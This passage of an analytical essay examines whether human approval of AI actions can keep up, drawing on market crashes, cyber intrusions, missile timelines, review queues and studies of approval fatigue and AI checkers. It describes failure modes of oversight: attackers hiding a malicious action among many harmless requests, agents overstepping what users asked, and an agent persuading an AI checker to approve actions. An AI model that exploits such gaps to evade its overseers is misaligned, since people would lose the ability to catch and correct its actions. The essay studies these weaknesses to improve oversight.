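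Fast and slow control can work together, as they do in people. Your hand looks clear if you hold it still and shake your head, but it blurs if you keep your head still and shake your hand just as fast. Leong and Doyle explain that the same muscles move your eyes in both cases, but a fast reflex corrects for head movement, while following your hand depends on slower vision.

A general AI could similarly leave the quick reactions to a simple program. Wen and colleagues had R1 write programs to play the games. This helped in the road-crossing game, where a short set of rules is enough. In Snake and in the cooking game, where a player has to guess what the partner will do next, it worked less well than having R1 choose moves directly. When a program is good enough, a person has time to check it before it runs, even if it then acts in milliseconds.

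Fast controllers also let engineers build machines that people can't control unaided. The X-29, an experimental American aircraft of the 1980s, was so unstable that a small disturbance would double in about 0.15 seconds. By the formula above, flying it by hand would have been like balancing a 70-centimetre stick for the whole flight, while also navigating and talking on the radio. Its computers adjusted the controls up to 40 times a second, and the pilot only chose where to go. The designers chose an unstable design to make the aircraft more agile.

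## How much time do markets and opponents leave?

Faster computers on the X-29 would not make the air respond any faster. In a market or a war, the response comes from other people and machines, which can also speed up. The time available for a decision may then shrink even though every physical process runs at the same pace as before.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, and shares briefly lost $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

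Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, linked the crash to one large sale. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of their report. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Their price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program set to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale carried out partly by hand.

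The 9% rule made the program sell faster whenever trading sped up. Each extra 10,000 contracts that other traders exchanged in one minute let the program sell another 900 in the next. Fast trading firms were buying contracts and quickly reselling them, often to each other. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, at the worst point these firms traded 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds while the price fell 1.7%.

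These firms traded heavily but held few contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders and the market's other middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the planned sale, so other buyers had to take the rest. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts, but long-term buyers bought only about 50,000.

The table combines the regulators' timeline with times published by CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-mini contracts trade.

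| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The company starts its sale |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini price drops 12.75 points, or 1.2%, in about half a second, and the exchange automatically pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to rise |
| 2:47:54 | A share in the consulting firm Accenture sells for one cent |
| 2:51 | The company's program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini price is nearly back to where it was before the fall |

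During the five-second pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. It then held an auction to find a new starting price. Five seconds is long enough for a person to notice that trading has stopped, but not to work out why, so the time to think can't have helped much. The pause more likely helped by letting buy orders build up, since fast selling had reduced them to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The price might have stopped falling even without the pause. But the company sold more than half of its contracts after trading resumed, while the price was rising, so the market could absorb the sale once enough buyers had arrived.

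The pause covered only one exchange. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, but orders then went to other exchanges with fewer buyers, according to CME Group. Less than two minutes later, an Accenture share that had been trading at about $40 sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

CME Group disputed the regulators' explanation. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that the sale made up less than 9% of trading while it was under way, and that the market was already falling. The 9% figure understates the sale's importance, because fast firms inflate total trading by reselling the same contracts many times. By 2:45 the program accounted for 35,000 of the 80,000 contracts that long-term sellers had sold, or about 44%.

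People at the company had 13 minutes to stop the program or set it to take account of the price. Once the final half-second drop had begun, only a machine could respond. People had decided beforehand how large a move should trigger the pause and how long the pause should last.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

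Knight had installed new software on the computers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight computers, which still contained a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened at 9:30, the new orders set off the old program. It was supposed to count the shares it traded and stop when it had traded enough, but a change in 2005 had disabled the counter. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed another $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning.

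No one could have approved 1,500 trades a second, but Knight's staff only had to make one decision, to disconnect the system, and they had plenty of time to make it. The first warning came at 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight's computers sent 97 emails about the problem, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages.

After 9:30, senior staff at Knight saw huge positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about a second. Knight had no automatic control to stop trading at the limit, and it had not told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system.

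The technicians therefore tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven computers where it was working properly. The old program then started running on those computers too.

Knight lost about $10 million for every minute the fault continued. At that rate, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million. Speed made the mistake expensive, but the fault continued for another 40 minutes because people didn't know what was happening and had no agreed plan for that situation. A slower system might only have delayed the loss if the same emails had gone unread.

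The firm also had a warning the year before, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after accidentally trading on test data. It fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

### Price swings faster than people

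Some price movements are over before anyone could react. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for rises or falls of more than 0.8% that took less than 1.5 seconds. The price also had to move at least ten times in the same direction without reversing. They found 18,520 such swings, an average of more than a dozen per trading day. Some lasted only 25 milliseconds.

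A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a problem and react. The researchers found that price swings lasting at least a second followed one statistical pattern, in which larger swings become rarer at a regular rate, but the pattern broke down when they included faster swings. They concluded that below about a second, people can no longer take part and machines compete only with each other.

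One simple model proposed to explain why such a market would be unstable assumes that traders choose what to do by looking at whether the price rose or fell in each of the last m periods. The model has 2^(m+1) strategies. If traders remember ten periods, there are 2,048 strategies, so 1,000 traders will mostly use different ones and their trades will partly cancel out. A program that has to act in milliseconds may have time to consider only three periods, which leaves 16 strategies. More than 60 traders on average then share each strategy and trade in the same direction at once. Doubling the number of traders makes typical price movements about 1.4 times as large when strategies are plentiful and twice as large when they are scarce.

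*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. It studied 100 heavily traded US shares and counted 526 swings in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, using nearly the same definition. The increase is partly due to one day in January 2021, which had 492 swings, 444 of them in American Airlines. Most swings happened just after the market opened or after it closed, when there are few orders. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices was widening before a swing began, and the largest jumps tended to involve few shares.

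This suggests that many swings begin when traders cancel their orders and leave a gap, so the next order moves the price a long way. This can happen without machines reacting to each other, and people can also cancel orders or place large ones. The researchers didn't have the full list of orders and could not rule out other causes.

On either explanation, people can't step in during the swing, but they can still make some of the decisions that lead to it. Someone who wants to sell a large number of shares can first check whether there are enough buyers, and a pension fund deciding whether to own an airline can usually take weeks. Only some trading decisions, such as whether to withdraw an offer after the price has moved, must be made within milliseconds.

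### How quickly do intruders spread?

Computer intruders leave more time than trading programs do, but less than they used to. Security companies measure "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first computer to others on the same network. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminals' average breakout time was 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 minutes the year before. The fastest was 27 seconds. In another case, intruders began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

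Suppose software detects the intruder immediately and asks a person for permission to disconnect the computer. If the person takes ten minutes to answer on average, as in the earlier example, the chance of an answer is about 94% within 29 minutes, 33% within four minutes and 4% within 27 seconds. Human approval could come in time to stop the average intruder in CrowdStrike's figures, but it would usually come too late to stop the fastest ones.

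More recent attacks have been at least as fast. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described attackers who sent nearly 200,000 requests to an AI service in two minutes, at a large cost to the victim. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reported that another group stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

Some criminals break into a network and then hand it over to another group. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, Kutscher (2026) reported that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Google Cloud (2026) argued that this makes sorting through alerts at human speed obsolete.

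That conclusion goes too far. The hand-over became faster largely because the two groups now prepare it in advance, and the second group still has to do its damage afterwards. The figure also comes from a company that sells automated security. Still, the faster hand-over means that defenders can no longer wait a few hours before investigating a minor break-in.

In the same investigations, intruders went undetected in the network for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In nearly half the cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from someone else. If nobody notices an intruder for two weeks, removing a ten-minute approval shortens the time from intrusion to response by about 0.05%. As with faster experiments, approval takes up much of that time only once detection is fast.

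AI is not yet the main reason for these times. Kutscher wrote that most successful intrusions in 2025 still resulted from ordinary human and organisational failures. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026), CrowdStrike said attackers were already quick to exploit new security flaws before the latest AI models arrived. CrowdStrike expects those models to make attackers faster still.

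### Launching and intercepting missiles

A missile's flight time matters most to a country that wants to fire its own missiles before the enemy's can destroy them. The table gives invented but plausible times for the steps of that decision, first with people doing most of the work and then with AI helping them.

| Step | Mostly people | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch and check the warning | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
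| Reach the leader and explain the situation | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Decide | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Send the order and fire | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 17 minutes | 11 minutes |

A missile takes 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, and AI gives the leader six more of those minutes to think. Between Islamabad and Delhi the flight takes 5 minutes, so the process is far too slow even with AI, and the leader's decision alone takes longer than the flight. Sandberg worried in particular about an accidental or unauthorised launch between Islamabad and Delhi, because there would be so little time to discuss what had happened.

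In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five. He was right, as sunlight reflecting off clouds had misled the satellites. A faster computer working from the same signals could have reached the wrong conclusion sooner. Petrov's judgement was valuable because he considered whether an attack of that size was plausible, which the warning system had left out.

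There is even less time to shoot down a missile soon after launch, while its engines are still burning and before it can release warheads and decoys. Each second of delay reduces the distance from which an interceptor can reach it. As a rough illustration, suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, detecting and tracking the missile takes 60 seconds, and interceptors waiting in orbit travel at 4 kilometres a second. An interceptor then has 120 seconds to reach the missile and can cover 480 kilometres.

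| Time spent on approval | Interceptor's reach | Interceptors needed in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 km | 1 times |
| 30 seconds | 360 km | 1.8 times |
| 60 seconds | 240 km | 4 times |
| 90 seconds | 120 km | 16 times |

The number grows so quickly because the area each interceptor can protect depends on the square of its reach. The calculation leaves out the missile's own movement and the time the interceptor needs to gain speed, but it shows that human approval is physically possible here, unlike with an airbag. Approval requires a lot more equipment, though, and a person with only 30 seconds might have little to add. A mistaken interception would also usually do less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, although it could destroy a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew.

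### When the environment is another machine

In the first section, the two theses gave different answers because thinking speed and the speed of events were separate quantities. When an AI faces an opponent, the response time of its environment is

the opponent's thinking time + the time needed to carry out its decision

If the opponent also uses AI, the first part of that sum is its AI's thinking time, which in some cases is nearly the whole sum. The table shows what happens when an opponent's decision time falls from ten minutes to one second. The times for carrying out the decision are examples.

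| Opponent's action | Time to carry it out | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a price on an exchange | 0.01 seconds | 10 minutes | 1 second |
| Changing the settings of a computer network | 20 seconds | 10 minutes 20 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Striking with a long-range missile | 30 minutes | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Sending troops by sea | 20 days | 20 days and 10 minutes | 20 days |

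The exchange has become about 600 times faster and now responds as fast as an AI can think, so under both theses there is no time for human approval. The theses still differ for the troops, where the second is right that the pace of the world sets the time limit.

As with the secret cryptographic weaknesses, the time a firm has to approve a decision depends on its rivals' AI, not its own. Once all the firms have bought the same faster program, they all have less time, and it makes little difference whether we attribute this to the AI or the environment.

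This also means a firm can't regain time for human approval by slowing down its own AI, because it would have to slow down its competitors.

### Why both sides speed up

Many contests depend only on who acts first. Suppose a trader offers to sell a share for $10.00, and news arrives that makes it worth $10.05. A rival who accepts the offer even one millisecond before the trader withdraws it gains five cents at the trader's expense. Kirilenko and colleagues found evidence of this in the E-mini market on the three days before the crash. When fast traders bought more than they sold in one second, the price tended to rise in the next, and it stayed higher for the following 20 seconds.

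Johnson and colleagues described firms' efforts to gain such leads. One project was laying a new cable under the Atlantic to save 5 milliseconds between the United States and Britain, and a new chip could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds, less than a millionth of a second. Sandberg cited an estimate that a one-millisecond lead was worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars.

Suppose two firms compete for trades worth 10 a day in total. If they are equally fast, they get 5 each. If only one has a person approve its trades, the other is faster and gets all 10. Without approval, a firm makes mistakes that cost it 3 a day. The table shows what one firm earns.

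| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps approval | 5 | 0 |
| Firm drops approval | 7 | 2 |

The firm earns 2 more by dropping approval, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop it and earn 2 each instead of the 5 each they would have earned by keeping it. Neither can get back to 5 alone, because a firm that restores approval while its rival does not will earn nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. A rule that binds both sides, such as a trading halt or an agreement on autonomous weapons, could change the result.

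Dropping approval always earns a firm an extra 5 before subtracting the cost of its mistakes, so a firm will drop it only if those mistakes cost less than 5. If they cost 6, both firms keep approval even without a rule requiring it. Knight's losses show that mistakes can be very expensive, but such losses are rare, and managers may underestimate a loss that hasn't happened yet. A firm may also ignore the harm it does to others. In 37 of the stocks Knight traded by mistake, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors bought and sold at the wrong prices.

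Sandberg made the same argument about speed in general. A company would normally stop paying for more speed once it cost more than it was worth. But if the fastest competitor takes nearly everything, overspending for a while can be worth it to drive out slower rivals. He cited a model in which teams race to build the first AI that would transform the world, and safety work slows them down. The teams tend to neglect safety, and they take more risks when they know how far the others have got.

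An army has a further reason to prepare to act without human approval, even if it would prefer to keep people involved. If it suspects that the other side might drop human approval during a war, it will want to be able to do the same at once. The other side may see these preparations and draw the same conclusion.

Speed isn't always an advantage. Thieves trying to steal data before anyone stops them need to be quick, but spies may do better by moving slowly and staying hidden. In the spying cases Mandiant investigated, the intruders had been inside their victims' networks for a median of 122 days. Traders looking for undervalued companies and governments negotiating a treaty may also gain more from a good decision than from an early one. The pressure to drop human approval is strongest where being slightly late is almost as bad as not acting at all.

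### What sets a limit to the race?

New York and London are about 5,600 kilometres apart. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a trading program in New York has to wait at least 37 milliseconds to see how the London market responds to its order. In an ordinary optical fibre, where light travels at about 70% of its full speed, the wait is about 53 milliseconds. Once programs think much faster than this, making them faster still gains almost nothing when they trade across the Atlantic. But these waits are far too short for a person to review and approve an order.

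Moving heavy objects is slow enough to leave time for human decisions. An AI could plan an invasion in a second, but soldiers would still have to load ships and move fuel and ammunition, usually where satellites can see them, so the defenders would have days or weeks to decide how to respond.

Decisions can be rushed even when preparations are slow, however. In 1914, European armies needed weeks to call up their soldiers and move them to the border by train. Germany's plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so each day that Russia prepared made the plan less likely to work. On 31 July, after Russia had begun to mobilise its whole army, Germany gave it 12 hours to stop, and declared war the next day. Germany set such a short deadline because it feared starting late, even though neither army was close to being ready.

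The best protection against having to rush is the ability to survive a first strike. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines that an enemy can't find does not need to fire before the incoming missiles land. Because the submarines would survive, its leaders can wait to see whether the attack is real, who launched it and how bad the damage is. The missiles' flight time no longer limits how long leaders have to decide on retaliation, although people in the target area still have only those minutes to take shelter. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile that crashed in Pakistan about seven minutes later. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan protested instead of firing back.

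Investors can do something similar. By 3:08, those who held on to their shares during the crash of 2010 had lost little from the sudden fall. Those who did badly included ordinary savers with standing instructions to sell if the price dropped, because their brokers sold automatically when there were hardly any buyers. But an investor who has borrowed to buy shares may not be able to wait, since the lender can demand repayment as soon as the price falls.

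A company with good backups can likewise investigate an intrusion before shutting everything down, at least if it worries more about losing its data than about someone else reading it. But Kutscher reported that criminals who hold data to ransom increasingly targeted backups in 2025, leaving victims to pay or rebuild.

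## Does the number of decisions matter more than their speed?

A company with good backups can take a day to decide what to do about one intrusion. But if its security software raises 500 alerts a day, one person spending five minutes on each would need more than 40 hours to read a day's worth. Most would go unread, even though each one could wait.

The argument that the pace of the world sets the time limit is weakest when an AI makes a large number of decisions. At one decision a second, it would make a million in less than 12 days. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 42 working years to approve them all, however slowly the world moved.

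### How a backlog grows

Suppose requests reach a reviewer at random times and she takes five minutes over each on average, so she can handle 12 an hour. Her review times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. If λ requests arrive each hour, the average time from sending a request to getting the answer is, in hours,

1/(12 − λ)

| Requests an hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to an answer |
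|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours |
| 12 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 6 requests an hour to 11 nearly doubles the work but makes answers take six times as long, because a reviewer with little spare time is slow to catch up after a busy spell. At 12 or more, she never catches up. At 24 an hour, each eight-hour day adds about 96 unanswered requests, which is another full day's work. After a week at that rate, a new request waits a week. In the wait-cost model, approval time now exceeds the decision window, even though no decision has become more urgent.

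The wait also depends on how much the reviews vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average time before a review starts:

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use, m is the average review time, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by m. If every review takes exactly five minutes and six requests arrive per hour, an answer takes 7.5 minutes on average. If nine reviews in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 41 minutes, the average review still takes five minutes, but an answer takes 22 minutes on average. An AI agent that mostly asks about routine matters and occasionally about something complicated could easily produce this pattern.

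A backlog can grow without limit only if agents keep sending requests while earlier ones wait. An agent that stops until it gets an answer never has more than one request in the queue. Suppose 12 such agents share the reviewer and each works for two hours between requests. Each answer takes about eight minutes. If the agents speed up and work for only a second between requests, nearly all of them are waiting at any moment, and each answer takes about an hour. The agents' speed has therefore made approval slower, even though the pace of the world hasn't changed. Their owner loses the time they spend waiting, but nothing goes ahead without approval.

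### Too many, too hard or too late

Approval can fail for reasons other than slow answers. The table separates three limits that people often treat as one when they say humans can't keep up with AI.

| Limit | How to recognise it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests | People judge one request well but a hundred badly | More reviewers or fewer requests |
| Requests too hard to understand | People judge even one request badly, with plenty of time | Clearer requests or more expert reviewers |
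| Deadlines too short | People judge well, but after the decision window has closed | Decisions made in advance |

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems that AI agents caused with people's files. Poor human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, since approving each action could mean answering hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the user was approving. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Both problems can occur even when there is no deadline.

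### Do people stop reading?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares two safeguards for a coding agent, one that sends a person five approval requests a day and one that sends 500. The second may be less safe, although it sounds safer, because by the three-hundredth harmless request the person may be approving everything without reading it, including the one that matters.

To estimate the effect, Turan labelled 125 possible agent actions, many of them hard to judge, as safe (42), needing approval (52) or needing to be blocked (31). Simple rules and a language model scored each action's risk, and a simulated reviewer checked every action above a chosen score. The reviewer made no mistakes in the first 10, 25 or 50 reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

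| Reviews before tiring | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that went ahead | If the program asked about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything was worse in all three cases, because harmless requests used up the attention the reviewer needed for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a reviewer who tired after 25 reviews, a program that asked about 88% of routine actions let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. After the same number of harmless actions, a program that asked about 26% of routine actions still stopped the malicious one every time.

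These results follow from the assumption about fatigue. If the reviewer had stayed equally reliable throughout, asking more often could only have helped. The simulated reviewer also never took a break.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers in a coding study had to approve or reject an agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

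So people did get worse, as Turan assumed, but about 83% would have approved the command even without any decline. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check.

Real users also approve nearly all requests. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent approved 93% of its requests. By August the figure was 97%. These rates are weaker evidence than the experiment, since a careful user would also approve most requests if most were harmless.

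However, surveys suggest that many users don't review approval requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

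Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that careful habits in one task don't always carry over to another. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. An action can do harm that never appears in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password.

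Bartolucci and Vivo show that when the queue is long, even a perfectly alert reviewer should check fewer requests, and check them less thoroughly, because each extra minute spent on one request delays all the others.

### When nobody is in a hurry

People also miss mistakes when they have few decisions to make and can take their time. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people each to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants moved on once the code passed the checks and they were satisfied with it.

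Participants fixed the hidden mistake in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the cases where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

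Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a similar problem among people without a software background. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that about 40% of those seven went ahead even in the group that had to approve every action. Eighteen requests are not many, and Yan calls the difficulty "semantic, not numerical", because people have to work out what an action will do from uninformative technical names. Some participants may also have approved an extra action because they liked the idea, which would not be a mistake.

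Mitchell and colleagues argue that a good approver must know the task, follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee the consequences of the next step. The agent produces a long record of its reasoning, its commands and their results. More time to read that record helps only up to a point, because the record may not show why the agent chose one tool over another or changed its plan.

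They also argue that relying on agents makes people worse at checking them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are to step in when it fails. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents let students finish tasks without understanding the code. Students who worked this way for years might never learn enough to review an agent's work. But the study lasted only about two hours, so a long-term loss of skill from using coding agents is plausible but hasn't been measured.

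### More reviewers or fewer requests?

Hiring more people can solve a simple shortage of reviewers. Three people sharing one queue could answer 24 requests an hour with an average response time of about seven minutes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the payments company Stripe accepts more than 1,300 code changes a week from AI agents after human review. If each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 650 hours a week, or about 16 full-time jobs, which a large company can afford. A hundred times as many changes would need 1,600 reviewers with the right expertise, and a company can run more copies of an AI much sooner than it can train those reviewers.

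Extra reviewers help less when requests are hard. If two people each independently catch 39% of mistakes, together they catch 63%. But in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of people who fixed the hidden mistake ranged from 75% in one task to 8% in another. For the hardest task, a second independent reviewer would raise the chance of catching the mistake from 8% to only 15%.

Another solution is to ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. This suggests they read the plans, although they may reject many because they prefer a different approach.

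A good plan can still go wrong later. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace where the errors began in 95 failed runs of AI agents. The errors began during setup or planning in only 37 of the runs. A person who approved only the plan would have had little chance of catching the errors in the other 58. The usual practice, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), is to check only the finished work, but by then the agent has already acted. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of both its plan and its finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

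A reviewer could also check a random sample. This works well for estimating how often an AI makes mistakes, because the accuracy of the estimate depends on how many decisions people check, not on how many the AI makes. If they check 300 decisions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are bad, whether the AI made 3,000 decisions or 3 million. But 1% of 3 million is 30,000 bad decisions, and nearly all of them would already have taken effect. The estimate also assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake they see. If they catch only 39% of mistakes and find none in 300 decisions, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 2.6% are bad.

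*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that if demand for review grows at a steady percentage rate and reviewers' time does not, reviewers can keep the backlog bounded only if the share of decisions they read falls towards zero. If the number of decisions doubled every year, a reviewer who reads all of them now could read only about one in a thousand in ten years.

It is usually better for people to review only the decisions that matter most. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If agents asked for approval only for those, a reviewer handling six requests an hour could oversee agents taking 750 actions an hour. People can reduce the number of requests further by setting standing rules that replace some of them.

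The difficulty is deciding which actions are risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. An AI that can tell when it is likely to be wrong also needs less supervision. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's.

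### Who checks an AI reviewer?

AI can also do some of the reviewing. In Anthropic's system, a second model reads the user's instructions and the agent's commands, and blocks commands that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. The testers rejected only six commands that the model would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

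This largely solves the problem of volume. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a thousand harmless actions an hour would produce about four false alarms, few enough for one person to handle.

It did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite other people's work.

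Anthropic took those cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed could not be in the test, so a good score is weak evidence that an AI reviewer can catch mistakes that people can't understand.

The checker may also share the agent's blind spots and miss the agent's mistakes. The agent might even persuade the checker to approve something, so Anthropic doesn't let the checker read the agent's explanations.

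Testing a checker is easier than approving every action. People can plant a thousand dangerous commands, count how many the checker misses and repeat the test whenever the system changes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's checker with invented attacks. The checker missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. But someone still has to think of the attacks, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

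AI can instead help a human reviewer work faster, for instance by summarising each request. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that faster work shortens a queue only if it reduces the total human time each task needs, including the time spent fixing mistakes that get through. Suppose a summary cuts the average review from five minutes to two, but in one case in ten the reviewer misses something that later takes 40 minutes to fix. Each request then takes six minutes of human time on average, so the reviewer can handle only ten an hour. If 11 requests arrive every hour, which she could previously handle with a one-hour wait, the backlog now keeps growing.

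### If the world stood still

If nothing changed while a request waited for approval, the human reviewer would never face too short a deadline. Prices would stay the same, intruders would copy no files, and nobody would need the result by a particular date.

The AI could still make more requests than the reviewer could answer, but the delay would do no harm. The reviewer would still answer 12 an hour, so an AI capable of a decision every second could carry out only one in 300 of its decisions. Its owner might then be tempted to tell the reviewer to read less, or to stop asking her, so that the AI could carry out the other 299. That temptation comes from wanting more from the AI, and it exists even if nothing in the outside world is changing.

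Some requests would also still be too hard for a reviewer to understand, even with unlimited time. She could learn more by running more tests, consulting experts or studying the subject for a year, but only if she knew she needed to. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study chose when to move on, and they were nearly as confident when they had missed a mistake as when they had fixed it.

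## What can people approve when there is no time to ask?

People can approve, in advance, a rule or a range of actions within which a machine may act without asking. This is *advance authorisation*. For example, nobody can approve an airbag's firing during a crash, but engineers can spend years testing and approving the rule that determines when it fires. One approved rule can replace thousands of separate requests, and people can take as long as they like to decide on it, but they have to decide without seeing the particular case.

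### Limits on trading

The simplest thing people can approve in advance is a limit. US brokers must automatically check orders against limits on price, size and total exposure before the orders reach an exchange. The checks take far less than a thousandth of a second, so they hardly slow trading down.

Knight Capital lost about 7% of the value of the shares it traded by mistake. If software had enforced the firm's $2 million limit on the account, a 7% loss would have been about $140,000, even if nobody yet understood the fault.

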